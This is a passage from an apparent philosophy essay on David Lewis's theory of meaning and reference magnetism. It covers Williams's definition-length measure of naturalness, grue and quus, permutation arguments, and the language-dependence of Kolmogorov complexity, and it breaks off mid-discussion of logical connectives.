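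*Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz 2006) gives an example of how strange the results can be. Mary orders a mushroom soup. In one world, the soup remains soup when nobody is looking, while in another it turns into a kangaroo and turns back before anyone looks again. Mary sees and does the same things in both worlds. Invented numbers make the swap explicit. The probabilities are for the two worlds if she orders, and not ordering has a desirability of 0.

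| World | Sensible probability | Sensible score | Swapped probability | Swapped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup stays soup | 0.99 | 10 | 0.01 | −100 |
| Soup becomes a kangaroo when unobserved | 0.01 | −100 | 0.99 | 10 |

On the sensible interpretation, the desirability of ordering is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9. The swapped interpretation adds the same two products in the opposite order, so it also gives 8.9. Both interpretations make it reasonable for Mary to order, but on the swapped one, she is almost certain that her soup will become a kangaroo when unobserved, and she hopes it will. Asking her does not help, because if she says that she wanted an ordinary mushroom soup, the interpreter can answer that she believes "ordinary mushroom soup" means soup of the kangaroo kind.

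The swap resembles the permutation argument, but it moves probabilities and scores between worlds rather than words between objects. In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis’s Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson uses it to revive Goodman's puzzle. Suppose an interpreter exchanges each world where all emeralds are green with the nearest world where all emeralds are grue. A person who expects the next emerald to be green is then interpreted as expecting it to be grue, and her actions are as reasonable as before.

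Lewis called his simplifications "dire". The model leaves out intentions, changes in basic values and the limits of people's logical ability. He conjectured that a fuller model would still allow perverse interpretations, but he did not prove it.

### Kangaroo soup and saucers of mud

Lewis added principles of charity to exclude the perverse interpretations. His version is more demanding than the rule that people mostly believe and say true things. An interpreter should give a person the attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived her life, so if she has lived among deceivers, the interpreter should count her as mistaken about many things. Naturalness is part of charity. A charitable interpreter will suppose that people are inclined to believe that things are green rather than grue, and that they want a long life, rather than a long life unless they were born on a Monday,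 in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks.

Other parts of charity have nothing to do with naturalness. One of Lewis's favourite examples was a basic desire for a saucer of mud. Mary's order would make sense if she wanted mud and thought that ordering soup was the way to get it. Perception partly limits this interpretation, because she should normally come to believe that the bowl contains soup when it arrives. But naturalness does not count against the desire itself, since, as Schwarz points out, a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup. Simplicity alone does not determine what an agent wants, so the interpreter also needs a principle about what people can reasonably want. The same is true of many bizarre beliefs, because someone who thinks that Napoleon won at Waterloo need not be thinking of any unnatural property.

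The kangaroo soup is different because it resembles grue. Its description has to combine soup, kangaroos and a condition about observers, so naturalness counts against it. Schwarz doubts that we need naturalness even here. A desire for such a soup is more unusual than a desire for mud, so a principle that excludes the desire for mud might well exclude this one too.

This depends on what makes a desire unusual. Being rare can't be what makes it unusual, because an interpreter could apply the same swap to everyone in the restaurant and make the desire common. Schwarz avoids the difficulty by stating the principles one at a time, without comparing Mary to anyone else. People do not have a basic desire for a saucer of mud, they do not believe that soup turns into kangaroos, and so on. He thinks our everyday understanding of minds could include all of these principles without deriving them from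 a general preference for natural content. But "and so on" has to cover endlessly many deviant contents, most of which nobody has thought of, and a list can be continued in deviant ways just as a series of sums can. Picking the right continuation requires some standard of similarity. Lewis's objective naturalness would provide one. Schwarz suspects that our subjective sense of what is natural might also be enough, and that Lewis was too quick to reject this as circular.

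### What did Lewis believe?

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals", Lewis first answers Putnam by applying naturalness to the referents of words, then sets language aside and applies it to thought. Readers disagree about which of the two accounts was his own theory.

According to Weatherson, the orthodox reading is that a predicate means the most natural property that is more or less consistent with its use. He lists Theodore Sider, Robert Stalnaker, Williams and, formerly, himself among its supporters. "Putnam's Paradox" seems to support this reading, since in it Lewis weighs the truth of our theory against the eligibility of its referents.

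Schwarz (2014), in *Against magnetism*, argues that there is no evidence that Lewis ever endorsed this view. Schwarz had written in his 2006 draft that Lewis worked out his theory of language in the 1960s and 1970s, before he believed in natural properties, and never announced that he had abandoned it. On that theory, the conventions behind sentence meaning consist of people's beliefs, intentions and expectations. Lewis also warned in "Putnam's Paradox" that he was accepting Putnam's focus on language for the sake of argument. He said it would be better to begin with thought, and a footnote cites the last section of "New Work", where he does so. Lewis sometimes defended positions he did not hold, and once published an attack on one of his own theories under the name of his cat, Bruce LeCatt.

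Weatherson agrees that naturalness acts on thought, but he gives it a larger role than Schwarz does. On his reading, naturalness affects which beliefs are reasonable, reasonableness affects which beliefs a charitable interpreter assigns, and those beliefs affect what words mean. Suppose a woman who has seen many green emeralds says "all emeralds are green". Her evidence justifies her in believing that all emeralds are green, but not that they are all grue. If "green" meant grue, she would be asserting something without good reason to believe it, and anyone who believed her would be foolish. So we should not interpret her and her listeners that way. Weatherson concludes that "meaning is use plus naturalness" is a useful rule of thumb but not Lewis's theory.

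Weatherson's reading creates a problem for Lewis. It requires a kind of naturalness that makes a property a reasonable basis for prediction, and Weatherson argues that this differs from the kind that matters in metaphysics. For example, we easily generalise about colours, but colours play no central part in the laws of nature. He adds that the kind needed for prediction might depend on how human beings generalise. The constraint would then come partly from us, which Lewis had wanted to avoid.

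In *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019) defend a more literal reading of "Putnam's Paradox". They hold that Lewis was a global descriptivist who used naturalness to make reference determinate, although he thought that the content of thought needed a similar constraint first. His earlier work had explained only how whole sentences get their truth conditions, and in their view he used the 1984 paper to explain how words get their referents. They cite his letters in support, including one from 2001 in which he says that fairly determinate content "of thought (or language)" requires reference magnetism.

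In his reply, *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz objects that Putnam's conclusion, that our total theory could not be false, was about sentences. He argues that a theory that only assigned referents to words, after convention had settled the truth conditions of sentences, would not address that conclusion. He finds the letters compatible with his own view, because a constraint on thought also indirectly constrains language. However, he concedes that a footnote in Lewis's 1993 paper "Many, but Almost One" counts against him. Lewis wrote there that some things are by nature more eligible than others to be "referents or objects of thought". Schwarz had earlier described the footnote as being only about thought, and he admits this was a mistake.

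The evidence favours Schwarz and Weatherson on the main point, since Lewis said it would be better to start with thought. In the footnote and the letters, he was also content to describe the outcome as a fact about reference.

The two theories can assign different meanings to the same word. Suppose that someone introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. Being a member of the Bush administration is far more natural than being either that or the number 7. Schwarz, who gives this example, objects that a direct constraint on words could make "poiu" mean only the members of the administration, without anyone knowing it. *Reference Magnetism*, a short note, distinguishes a weak version of the theory, on which naturalness only breaks ties that use leaves open, from versions on which it can override use. The objection does not apply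 to the weak version, because the explicit definition of "poiu" leaves no tie to break. But the balance that Lewis described in "Putnam's Paradox" does allow naturalness to override use. If naturalness acts only through thought, a word cannot mean something other than what all its speakers use it to communicate.

The constraint is harder to state precisely when it applies to thought. Lewis measured the naturalness of a single property by the length of its definition. But in his model, an interpretation of a mind assigns probabilities and scores to entire worlds, and he said very little about how the naturalness of properties should affect those numbers. Most attempts to give eligibility a definite score have dealt with words instead of thought.

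## How the eligibility score works

Merrill's original proposal treated naturalness as pass or fail rather than scoring it. Lewis set it out in *New Work* for a simple language in which every non-logical word is a predicate. The proposal divides all properties into natural and unnatural ones. A class is an eligible extension for a predicate if its members are exactly the things that share some natural property. An eligible interpretation gives every predicate an eligible extension, and the right interpretation is an eligible one that makes the total theory true.

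In the example from the permutation proof, Ann and Ben run and Cal does not. Suppose that Ann and Ben are the only pair who share a natural property that the third person lacks. There are six ways to shuffle the three people, counting the one that leaves everyone in place. Four of these fail because they give "runs" an extension that contains Cal and just one of the others. The two that pass are the ordinary interpretation and the one that swaps Ann with Ben, which leaves the class of runners unchanged. "Ann" could therefore still stand for Ben, but "runs" has its ordinary extension.

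Lewis required any answer to Putnam to allow that a theory could be false on every eligible interpretation. A strict cutoff for eligibility can meet this requirement if natural properties are sparse, but Lewis rejected a cutoff because he could find no good place to put it. If only perfectly natural properties were eligible, people could not have words for cats and puddles, but they do. If every property with a finite definition in perfectly natural terms were eligible, grueness and many much worse properties would be too, perhaps enough of them to bring back the deviant interpretations. So Lewis made eligibility a matter of degree and let other considerations outweigh it.

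### The length of a definition

Lewis only outlined his measure, the length of a property's shortest definition. Williams worked it out in enough detail to give a procedure for scoring interpretations.

1. Take the candidate interpretations of the language.
2. For each word, define the meaning that the interpretation assigns to it. The definition may use only predicates for perfectly natural properties and a small stock of logical words, such as "and", "not", "all" and "is identical to". These make up the canonical language.
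3. Many definitions will pick out the same meaning. Find the shortest and measure its length.
4. Add up the lengths for all the words in the language.
5. Weigh the total against how well the interpretation fits the use of the language. The interpretation with the best balance is correct, and if several tie, they are equally correct.

A formula φ(x) of the canonical language defines a property P if, necessarily, a thing has P exactly when φ(x) is true of it. "Necessarily" keeps apart properties that merely happen to belong to the same things, such as having a heart and having kidneys. As a simple measure of length, Williams suggests counting connectives, the words that build longer formulas out of shorter ones. Then

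d(P) = the smallest number of connectives in any formula that defines P,

cost of an interpretation = the sum, over all words w, of d(the meaning it assigns to w).

A larger number means a less natural property or a less eligible interpretation. In Williams's example, having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, so each has degree 0. The property of having both has degree 1, because its definition contains one "and".

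To apply this to grue, pretend for the moment that green, blue and being examined before t are all perfectly natural. Green then needs no connectives. The definition of grue is

(x is examined before t **and** x is green) **or** (**not** x is examined before t **and** x is blue).

The definition of grue contains four connectives, so grue scores 4 and green scores 0. No definition that uses only "and", "or" and "not" is shorter. Being examined before t helps to make green things grue and prevents blue things from being grue, so the definition has to mention it twice, once with a "not". With green and blue, that makes four simple formulas, and joining them takes three more connectives.

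Colours are not really basic in Lewis's scheme. Suppose that it takes g connectives to define green in physical terms, b to define blue and e to define being examined before t. With these definitions substituted in, the formula for grue has 4 + g + b + 2e connectives, compared with g for green, so the gap grows from 4 to 4 + b + 2e. The total for grue is only an upper limit, however, because there might be a different, shorter way to define it.

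The count also depends on which connectives are available. A connective meaning "the second if the first, otherwise the third" would reduce grue's count from 4 to 1 in the simple example. Williams points out that the measure would become trivial if there were no limit on connectives, and suggests that some logical operations, such as conjunction and negation, are themselves natural, while a contrived one with twenty-five places is not. One could also replace the count with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Williams expects such changes to make no essential difference to the argument. Lewis called measuring the simplicity of a formulation "an unsolved and difficult problem", but said it was no longer insoluble once the basic vocabulary was fixed.

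For plus and quus, the comparison can only be informal, since it is unclear how to define addition in terms of charge and mass. But the definition of quus given earlier uses plus. In full, z is the result of x quus y if

(x and y are both less than 57, and z is x + y) or (x and y are not both less than 57, and z is 5).

If each "both" is written out as an "and", the definition of quus adds six connectives to the definition of plus, not counting any needed to define "less than 57" and "5". One of the six is "or", the disjunction that, for Lewis, made quadding less natural than adding. Kripke's sceptic can raise the threshold to a number too long for anyone to add, but the definition of quus still needs a clause for large numbers, so it remains longer than the definition of plus.

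Definition length also helps make sense of why Lewis ranked silver above metal and metal above green. A chemist can identify silver by the 47 protons in each of its atoms. A definition of metal has to cover dozens of elements, by listing them or describing how their electrons behave. Green things may have nothing in common chemically, so a definition of green has to describe the light they reflect, and perhaps human eyes as well. But Lewis also thought a property was more natural if it belonged only to things with clear boundaries, like his cat Bruce, and a count of connectives need not reflect this.

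### Scoring a whole language

A ranking of properties by naturalness does not automatically provide the ranking of interpretations that metasemantics needs. Williams shows this with a language that has three predicates, "rock", "tree" and "human", and three interpretations, A, B and C. Suppose we know only how the interpretations rank on each word, from the one that assigns the most natural property to the one that assigns the least natural. For "rock" the order is A, B, C, for "tree" it is B, C, A, and for "human" it is C, A, B. A does better than B on two of the three words, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two. These comparisons form a cycle, as majority votes sometimes do, so they don't rank the interpretations.

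Numbers break the circle because they measure how much more natural one property is than another. The following numbers are invented, but they are consistent with those three orders.

| Word | Cost on A | Cost on B | Cost on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| "tree" | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| "human" | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 7 |

B has the lowest total. Adding makes sense here because lengths are quantities with a zero and a fixed unit. Some philosophers treat "more natural than" as basic instead of defining it by length. They don't have to define trees in terms of particles, but they need another way to get from the naturalness of single words to that of a whole language. Williams notes that Hansen and Morreau have since argued that a version of Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting systems, raises a problem for this approach.

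The total has to include the meanings of names, prepositions and adverbs, and the rules for combining words, as well as the meanings of predicates. If it left out the rules, an interpreter could hide the deviance there. For example, an interpretation could apply "is a city" to everything that is not a city, and add a rule that "London is a city" is true when London is not in the predicate's extension. The score has to count the "not" in the rule as well as the one in the predicate. Williams therefore suggests writing out the entire theory of meaning in the canonical language, with a clause for each word and each rule, and measuring its length. Apart from a constant, the clause for a word is as long as the definition of its meaning, so this gives the same result as adding up the definitions.

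### What a false sentence costs

Eligibility and fit are different quantities, and Lewis did not say how to convert one into the other. He wrote only that the terms of trade between them are vague.

To add a conversion rate to the simple example, suppose that each accepted sentence that comes out false counts for as much as w connectives. If green and grue fit the use of "green" equally well, green wins by 4 whatever w is. Now suppose that philosophers accept three sentences containing the word "grue" that are true if it means grue and false if it means green. Assigning grue carries a penalty of 4 connectives, and assigning green carries a penalty of 3w, so grue wins if w is greater than 1⅓. If the conversion rate is so vague that any value between 1 and 2 is acceptable, there is no fact about which of the two the word means. Philosophers have written a great many sentences about grue, including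 its definition, so any reasonable rate gives the right answer, which is grue.

The trade-off can also favor an interpretation that makes some of the speakers' beliefs false. Before Einstein, people believed that whether two distant events were simultaneous did not depend on who was measuring. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, says that we could find some "devious interpretation" of their word "simultaneous", full of disjunctions, on which more of what they believed was true. But we prefer to say that they were talking about simultaneity and were wrong about it. To give this result, the preference for natural meanings has to be strong enough to outweigh the devious interpretation's better fit, not just break ties.

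The preference for natural properties cannot be too strong, however. In Lewis's scheme, being an electron has a very short definition and being a cat has an enormous one. Interpreting "cat" to mean electron would give the word a much shorter definition, but it would make nearly everything people say about cats false. Those false sentences must count for more than the shorter definition. Lewis raised this difficulty himself, observing that people had words for sticks, stones and cats long before they had any for the colour and flavour of quarks. He answered that the correct interpretation is the one that does best on balance, even if another is far more natural.

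This is reasonable, but it requires a conversion rate that penalizes false sentences enough to protect the ordinary meaning of "cat", but not so much that people couldn't have been wrong about simultaneity. Nobody can say whether such a rate exists without the lengths of some real definitions. No rate would rule out an interpretation that was much shorter and also fitted perfectly, and an interpretation on which all our words are about numbers might be like that.

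### Why permuted interpretations are longer

Williams admits to having no clue what a definition of shoes or string in terms of microphysics would look like. The claim that ordinary interpretations score better than shuffled ones therefore rests on an indirect argument, which doesn't require any definitions because we describe a shuffled interpretation by starting from the ordinary one.

Take the smallest possible shuffle. In an example from Williams, "Billy" stands for the Taj Mahal, "Taj Mahal" stands for Billy, and everything else keeps its name. To keep "Billy is human" true, "is human" must now apply to x if and only if

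(x is human and x is not Billy) or x is the Taj Mahal.

Suppose it takes n connectives to define being human, b to define being Billy and t to define being the Taj Mahal. On this description, the new meaning of "human" takes n + b + t + 3 connectives, where the old one took n. The two names don't change the total, because they have only swapped their connective counts. Predicates that apply to both Billy and the Taj Mahal, or to neither, don't change it either, because they keep their extensions. But every predicate that applies to just one of them needs an extra clause, and there are thousands of these, such as "is made of marble", "has a mother" and "attracts tourists".

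Larger shuffles follow the same pattern. Let φ be any permutation of the things in the world, and suppose the shortest definition of the ordinary meaning of "runs" has n symbols. On the shuffled interpretation, "runs" applies to whatever φ assigns to the runners. The only general way we have to describe this class is to add a reference to φ to the definition of running, which takes at least n + 1 symbols. This count favours the sceptic, because the canonical language has no symbol for φ. A complete description would have to define φ, and defining a permutation that moves everything in the universe at random could take far more symbols than defining running.

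To show that the shuffled interpretation is as eligible as the ordinary one, a sceptic would have to find descriptions of the shuffled meanings that average no more than n symbols. The permutation argument does not provide any, so Williams concludes that Lewis has an effective answer to it.

### A shorter description might exist

Answering the argument does not prove its conclusion false. The score depends on the shortest possible description, and n + 1 is only the length of the shortest one we have found, so a shorter one may exist. Lewis's theory does not provide what Williams calls a "safety result", a guarantee that every crazy shuffle leads to a less eligible interpretation.

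A shuffle could do better than n + 1. Suppose a predicate applies to the things that have both positive charge and unit mass, at a cost of 1, and a permutation φ happens to map exactly these things onto the things that have a third perfectly natural property. We can describe the new extension as "whatever φ assigns to the things with positive charge and unit mass", but we can also describe it just by naming the third property, which costs 0. One such coincidence is not enough for the sceptic, because higher costs for the rest of the vocabulary could cancel the saving. If predicates stand for properties rather than extensions, the coincidence also has to hold in other possible worlds.

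Such luck must be rare. Suppose a predicate applies to 50 of the 100 objects in a world. A random permutation is equally likely to carry its extension onto any class of 50 objects, and there are about 10²⁹ such classes. If descriptions are strings of 0s and 1s, only about 10²⁴ of them are shorter than 80 bits, so the chance that the new extension has one of these is less than 1 in 80,000. But the sceptic needs only one suitable permutation and does not have to choose it at random. We also cannot always check whether an extension has a short description, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given string.

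Symmetry is the most likely source of exceptions. Suppose the universe repeats itself endlessly in both directions, with an exact duplicate of our surroundings in each region. Let φ send each thing to its duplicate in the next region. Because φ sends runners to runners and cities to cities, every predicate keeps its ordinary extension and is as eligible as before. Only the reference of names changes. "London" now refers to a distant city just like London, and a definition in general physical terms applies equally to both cities.

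Williams replies by considering the word "I". If someone in London says "I am in London" and "London" stands for the distant city, then "I" must stand for the speaker's duplicate, or the sentence will be false. The meaning of "I" is a rule that picks out a person on each occasion of speech. Ordinarily it picks out whoever is speaking, but after the shuffle it picks out the duplicate of whoever is speaking, which takes slightly longer to state. The ordinary interpretation therefore scores better, provided that the score counts "I" as well as predicates. This is the n + 1 argument again, so it doesn't guarantee the result here either.

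Mathematics has a symmetry that this reply does not touch. The number i is a square root of −1, but −i is one too. If we replace i with −i throughout, so that each complex number a + bi becomes a − bi, all sums and products still come out right. For example,

(1 + 2i)(3 + i) = 1 + 7i

becomes

(1 − 2i)(3 − i) = 1 − 7i,

which is also true. "Plus" and "times" apply to exactly the same numbers as before, so they cost no more. Any description of i in terms of addition and multiplication, such as "a number whose square is −1", fits −i equally well. The same trick does not work for 1 and −1, because 1 × 1 = 1 would become (−1) × (−1) = −1, which is false. Nobody stands closer to i than to −i, so there is nothing like "I" to break the tie, and naturalness seems unable to determine which of the two roots "i" names.

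Williams doubts that these cases should worry Lewis. We can be fairly confident that our universe does not repeat itself in this way, and we may accept that "i" is indeterminate, since no mathematics depends on which root it names. To refute Lewis, an interpretation would have to fit all our use of the language, be at least as simple as the ordinary interpretation, and be crazy. Taking "i" to name the other root of −1 is hardly crazy, unlike taking "cherry" to refer to cats.

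### Newton's "mass" and Quine's rabbits

Lewis took his example of moderate indeterminacy, Newton's "mass", from a 1973 paper by Hartry Field. Modern physics distinguishes an object's rest mass, which is the same for all observers, from its relativistic mass, which also includes its energy of motion and so depends on the observer. For an object moving at 60% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 25% greater. For one moving at 300 metres per second, the difference is less than one part in a trillion, so nobody working before Einstein would have noticed it.

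Newton's followers believed that an object's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity, and that its mass is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass makes only the first belief true, and rest mass only the second. Field concluded that there was no fact about which one they meant. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, their word "mass" "partially refers" to both.

Williams uses the same case to argue for reference magnetism. Physicists today generally use "mass" for rest mass, which they find more interesting because it does not depend on a frame of reference. If we want to say that Newton had theories about mass in our sense, something must have broken the tie in favour of rest mass, and naturalness could have done so. Lewis put mass on his provisional list of perfectly natural properties. If that means rest mass, it scores 0, and relativistic mass scores worse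 because its definition also has to mention speed. If energy and momentum were the basic quantities instead, relativistic mass would have the shorter definition.

This need not conflict with Lewis's use of the example, because he gave it before introducing eligibility, to show what descriptions alone can leave undecided. One can therefore accept Field's claim that use does not settle what the word meant and still think it had a definite meaning. The case does not show that naturalness made the meaning definite, because, as Williams notes, a causal theorist could give the same verdict by holding that rest mass has effects and relativistic mass does not.

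Lewis also expected eligibility to leave some indeterminacy. W. V. Quine had imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", because such parts, like an ear still joined to its rabbit, are present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist can't settle the question by asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because the words translated as "the same as" could mean "part of the same rabbit as". Rabbit parts and Quine's other candidates seemed to Lewis "only a little, if any, less eligible than rabbits themselves".

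It is hard to use the score to show that the word is indeterminate between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part". The obvious definition of an undetached rabbit part mentions rabbits and then adds something, so it is longer than the definition of a rabbit. Reinterpreting "the same as" adds more length, because identity is part of the canonical language's logical vocabulary and adds none. If the two interpretations fit equally well, it doesn't matter that the trade-off between fit and eligibility is vague. The rabbit interpretation still scores better by however many connectives separate the two. For the word to be indeterminate, very small differences in length must not count.

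But if very small differences do not count, one extra symbol is not enough to rule out a shuffled interpretation either. A defender of Lewis then needs the shuffled interpretation to be longer by a clear margin. It probably is for Billy and the Taj Mahal, because thousands of predicates would each need a clause that mentions both, and neither has a short description in the language of physics.

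## Which vocabulary the length is measured in

Green scored 0 and grue scored 4 because green and blue were among the basic predicates. Goodman's partner predicate, bleen, lets us run the calculation the other way. Suppose that grue, bleen and being examined before t are the basic properties. A thing x is then green if and only if

(x is examined before t **and** x is grue) **or** (**not** x is examined before t **and** x is bleen).

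This definition has four connectives, so green now scores 4 and grue scores 0. Neither emeralds nor anyone's use of the word "green" has changed. The length of a definition depends on the vocabulary we write it in, so asking which of two properties has the shorter definition makes no sense until we choose a vocabulary.

The reversal needs bleen as well as grue. Something that nobody examines before t is grue only if it is blue, so neither an unexamined emerald nor an unexamined ruby is grue. We need bleen to distinguish them, because only the emerald is bleen.

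Quus discards far more information. Whenever one of the numbers is 57 or more, the result is 5, and the largest result quus ever gives is 56 + 56 = 112. Now exchange the numbers 200 and 300 everywhere. Every fact about quus stays the same, because neither number is ever a result and both have the same effect when we put them in. But the exchange turns the truth 100 + 100 = 200 into the falsehood 100 + 100 = 300. So no definition that uses only quus, "less than 57", "5" and logic can pick out plus, whatever its length. A sceptic who wants to reverse the scores has to add a companion function, which we can call quum:

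x quum y = 5, if x and y are both less than 57

x quum y = x + y, otherwise.

With both functions as basic, z is the result of x plus y if

(x and y are both less than 57, and z is x quus y) or (x and y are not both less than 57, and z is x quum y).

If we write each "both" as an "and", this takes six connectives, the same number that the definition of quus added to plus. The symmetry is complete, and the constant answer 5 plays the role that blue plays in Goodman's example.

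### A theory in one short axiom

Lewis ran into the same difficulty in his account of laws, on which the laws belong to the system of truths that best combines simplicity with information. Chen and Goldstein (2021), in *Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time*, illustrate how systems compete with a world of charged particles and electromagnetic fields. One system lists the charge and the field at every point of space and time, which is very informative but far too long. Another contains only the sentence "things exist", which is short but gives almost no information. The five equations of classical electrodynamics are both simple and informative, so they are the laws.

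Suppose we add a predicate F that is true of everything in any world where a certain theory T holds, and of nothing in any other world. The single axiom "everything is F" is then equivalent to T, however complicated T is. Lewis pointed out that if any theory can be made this simple, the best system might as well contain every truth. All regularities would then be laws, including accidental ones. He therefore allowed only systems whose basic predicates stand for perfectly natural properties, which rules out F.

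Chen (2022), in *Strong Determinism*, argues that this reasoning needs revision, because Lewis describes F in two ways. If F applies to the things in every world where T holds, "everything is F" implies T and nothing more. For the axiom to imply every truth, F must apply only to the things in the actual world, so that the axiom rules out all other worlds. Chen calls a theory strongly deterministic if its laws allow only one possible history of the universe, in which case every truth about the contents of the universe follows from them. Lewis thought this "must be wrong", but Chen considers it possible and constructs an example, a many-worlds version of quantum mechanics with an extra law that fixes how the universe began. Chen does find it absurd that F would make every world strongly deterministic regardless of what happens in it. That should depend on the world rather than on a choice of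 predicates, so Lewis still has a reason to want natural properties.

Chen's revision matters less for meaning than for laws. Even on the weaker reading of F, any theory can be stated as one short axiom, which makes comparisons of length useless. Schwarz notes that a suitably contrived language can express any theory or any data with a single letter. For interpretations, the counterpart of F would be a stock of basic predicates for shuffled meanings. If "is assigned by φ to a runner" were basic, the shuffled meaning of "runs" would need no definition.

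### The constant in Kolmogorov complexity

Computer scientists have a theorem about changing languages that might seem to solve the problem. A universal machine is one that can imitate any other computing machine if given the right instructions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a universal machine U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x. According to the invariance theorem, for any two suitable universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

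|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

To prove it, take the shortest program that makes V print x, and put in front of it an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. The combined program makes U print x, and it is longer than the original only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. The same argument works with U and V swapped. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of the programming languages LISP and Python, whose complexity values never differ by more than some fixed number of bits. The machines have to be "suitable" because a universal machine might require its programs in a very wasteful code, such as tally marks, and the difference would then grow with the length of the program.

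For long strings the constant hardly matters. If c is 500 bits and a string has a complexity of ten million bits, changing machines alters the figure by at most 0.005%. But eligibility often depends on comparing two short definitions. Suppose the definition of grue is g bits longer than that of green on U. On V, green's could be c bits longer than before and grue's c bits shorter, so the theorem guarantees that green's stays shorter only if g is greater than 2c. In the simple example, the definition of grue has eight symbols (four connectives and four predicates) and the definition of green has one, so at five bits per symbol, g is 35. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Andrei Kolmogorov, who expected the estimates from different reasonable machines to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. If c is 200, the guarantee requires a gap of more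 than 400 bits, far more than the 35 in the example.

If unreasonable machines are allowed, there is no limit to how much the choice of machine can change a string's complexity. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build such a machine from an ordinary universal machine and a string that only a long program can produce. Altering the machine so that one very short program makes it run the long one leaves it universal but makes the string simple. So for any given string, as *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes, there is a machine on which its complexity is minimal. There can also be a machine on which a row of zeros is more complex than any other string of the same length. Such machines are the computational equivalent of Lewis's predicate F.

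A related debate concerns Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which gives a hypothesis a higher initial probability the shorter its program is. A program's length depends on the machine it is written for, so different machines give different probabilities. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) sets out the standard reply that the predictions converge as more data come in. Reference magnetists can't use this reply. Data reduce the influence of the machine by counting against hypotheses that predict badly, but a shuffled interpretation gives every sentence the same truth value as the ordinary one. No further use of the language will count against it, so any advantage it gets from the choice of machine is permanent.

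Theorists of Kolmogorov complexity usually avoid the problem by trusting only results that hold for every universal machine, and *Realism about the external world* (2026) recommends the same practice for its own predictions. This policy would leave reference magnetists with very little, because for any two finite descriptions some machine makes the worse one shorter. If we exclude contrived machines, a shuffle that moves everything in the universe at random still loses by an enormous margin. But the exchange of Billy and the Taj Mahal loses by less than it did when we counted connectives word by word, because thousands of predicates then each needed an extra clause. A program that specifies the whole interpretation can describe the exchange once and apply it to every entry, so the gap between the two interpretations is at most the length of that description plus a short instruction to apply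 it. In this case, replacing connectives with Kolmogorov complexity removes most of the margin, although Williams expected the change to make no essential difference.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the choice of machine one of the outstanding problems in the field. It shows that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a code for describing other machines, and suggests that it is easier to argue that a code is natural. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, made a more ambitious attempt to identify the natural machines using the theory of computation itself. His idea was that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate, so he studied a process in which machines imitate one another at random. If the process settled down, the share of time it spent on each machine would measure how natural that machine is, without anyone having to choose a language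 first. He proved that the process never settles down for the set of all machines, and suggested that every other attempt to remove the constant must fail too. Restricting the process to a subclass of machines can help, but then someone has to choose the subclass.

So the vocabulary has to come from elsewhere, and Lewis took it from physics. The further question of why a physical vocabulary should help determine what people mean arises only if definitions in that vocabulary have roughly the right lengths.

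### Physical predicates and logical words

The canonical language that Williams attributes to Lewis has physical predicates and the usual logical words, and it might also have a way to talk about several things together and a word for the overlap of two objects. Several choices about its vocabulary would therefore remain open even if physics were finished.

Some of the choices are between equivalent sets of basic terms. Alfred Tarski based Euclidean geometry on two relations, "between" and "congruent", but Mario Pieri needed only one, "x and y are equally far from z". In topology, one can take "open region" as basic and define "closed region", or the reverse. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, think it would be embarrassing to insist that only one of "open region" and "closed region" is perfectly natural. The choice changes the length of a definition by only a few symbols, but the definitions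 of "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" also differ in length by only a few symbols.

A bigger choice is which mass properties or relations to treat as basic. If each exact mass, such as 4.183748 grams, is a basic property, a law that relates mass to other quantities becomes a disjunction with a clause for every mass. If we start from relations such as "the mass of x is between the masses of y and z", the laws can be short. But having a mass of one kilogram, which scored 0 in Williams's example, is then no longer basic.

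Allowing names in the language causes problems, and so does excluding them. Without names, "lives in Oxford" may have no definition, as Dorr and Hawthorne point out. If the language has names for properties and the word "instantiates", every property has an equally short definition of the form "instantiates p". Allowing names only for particular objects also causes problems. Some philosophers believe in so many objects that one of them consists, in each possible world, of all and only the grue things in that world. A name for this object would give grue a very short definition.

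We can't use length to choose the vocabulary too, by preferring the one in which the true theory of the world is shortest. In *Naturalness of Properties and Simplicity of Theories*, Drobňák (2019) imagines a rival to our physics that predicts everything equally well but describes the world in terms of "energetic vibrations" instead of mass, charge and spin. If we write both theories in the vocabulary of our physics, ours will almost certainly be shorter. If we write each theory in its own vocabulary, we have to decide how much a symbol of one counts relative to a symbol of the other, and we can't decide that without already knowing which theory is simpler. Requiring the basic properties to describe the world completely and vary independently of one another doesn't help, because, as Dorr and Hawthorne note, if a set of properties satisfies both requirements, so does the set of their negations.

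### Sider's joints for logic

Lewis applied naturalness to properties and relations, and this does not settle which logical words a definition may use. The choice of logical words can reverse a ranking even when the predicates stay the same. Let F and G now be two perfectly natural properties. With "and", "or" and "not", having both properties costs 1, since its definition is "F and G", while not having both costs 2. But logicians can define all three words from the single connective "not both". In a language with only that connective, not having both properties costs 1. Having both costs 3, because the shortest definition is

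(F **not both** G) **not both** (F **not both** G).

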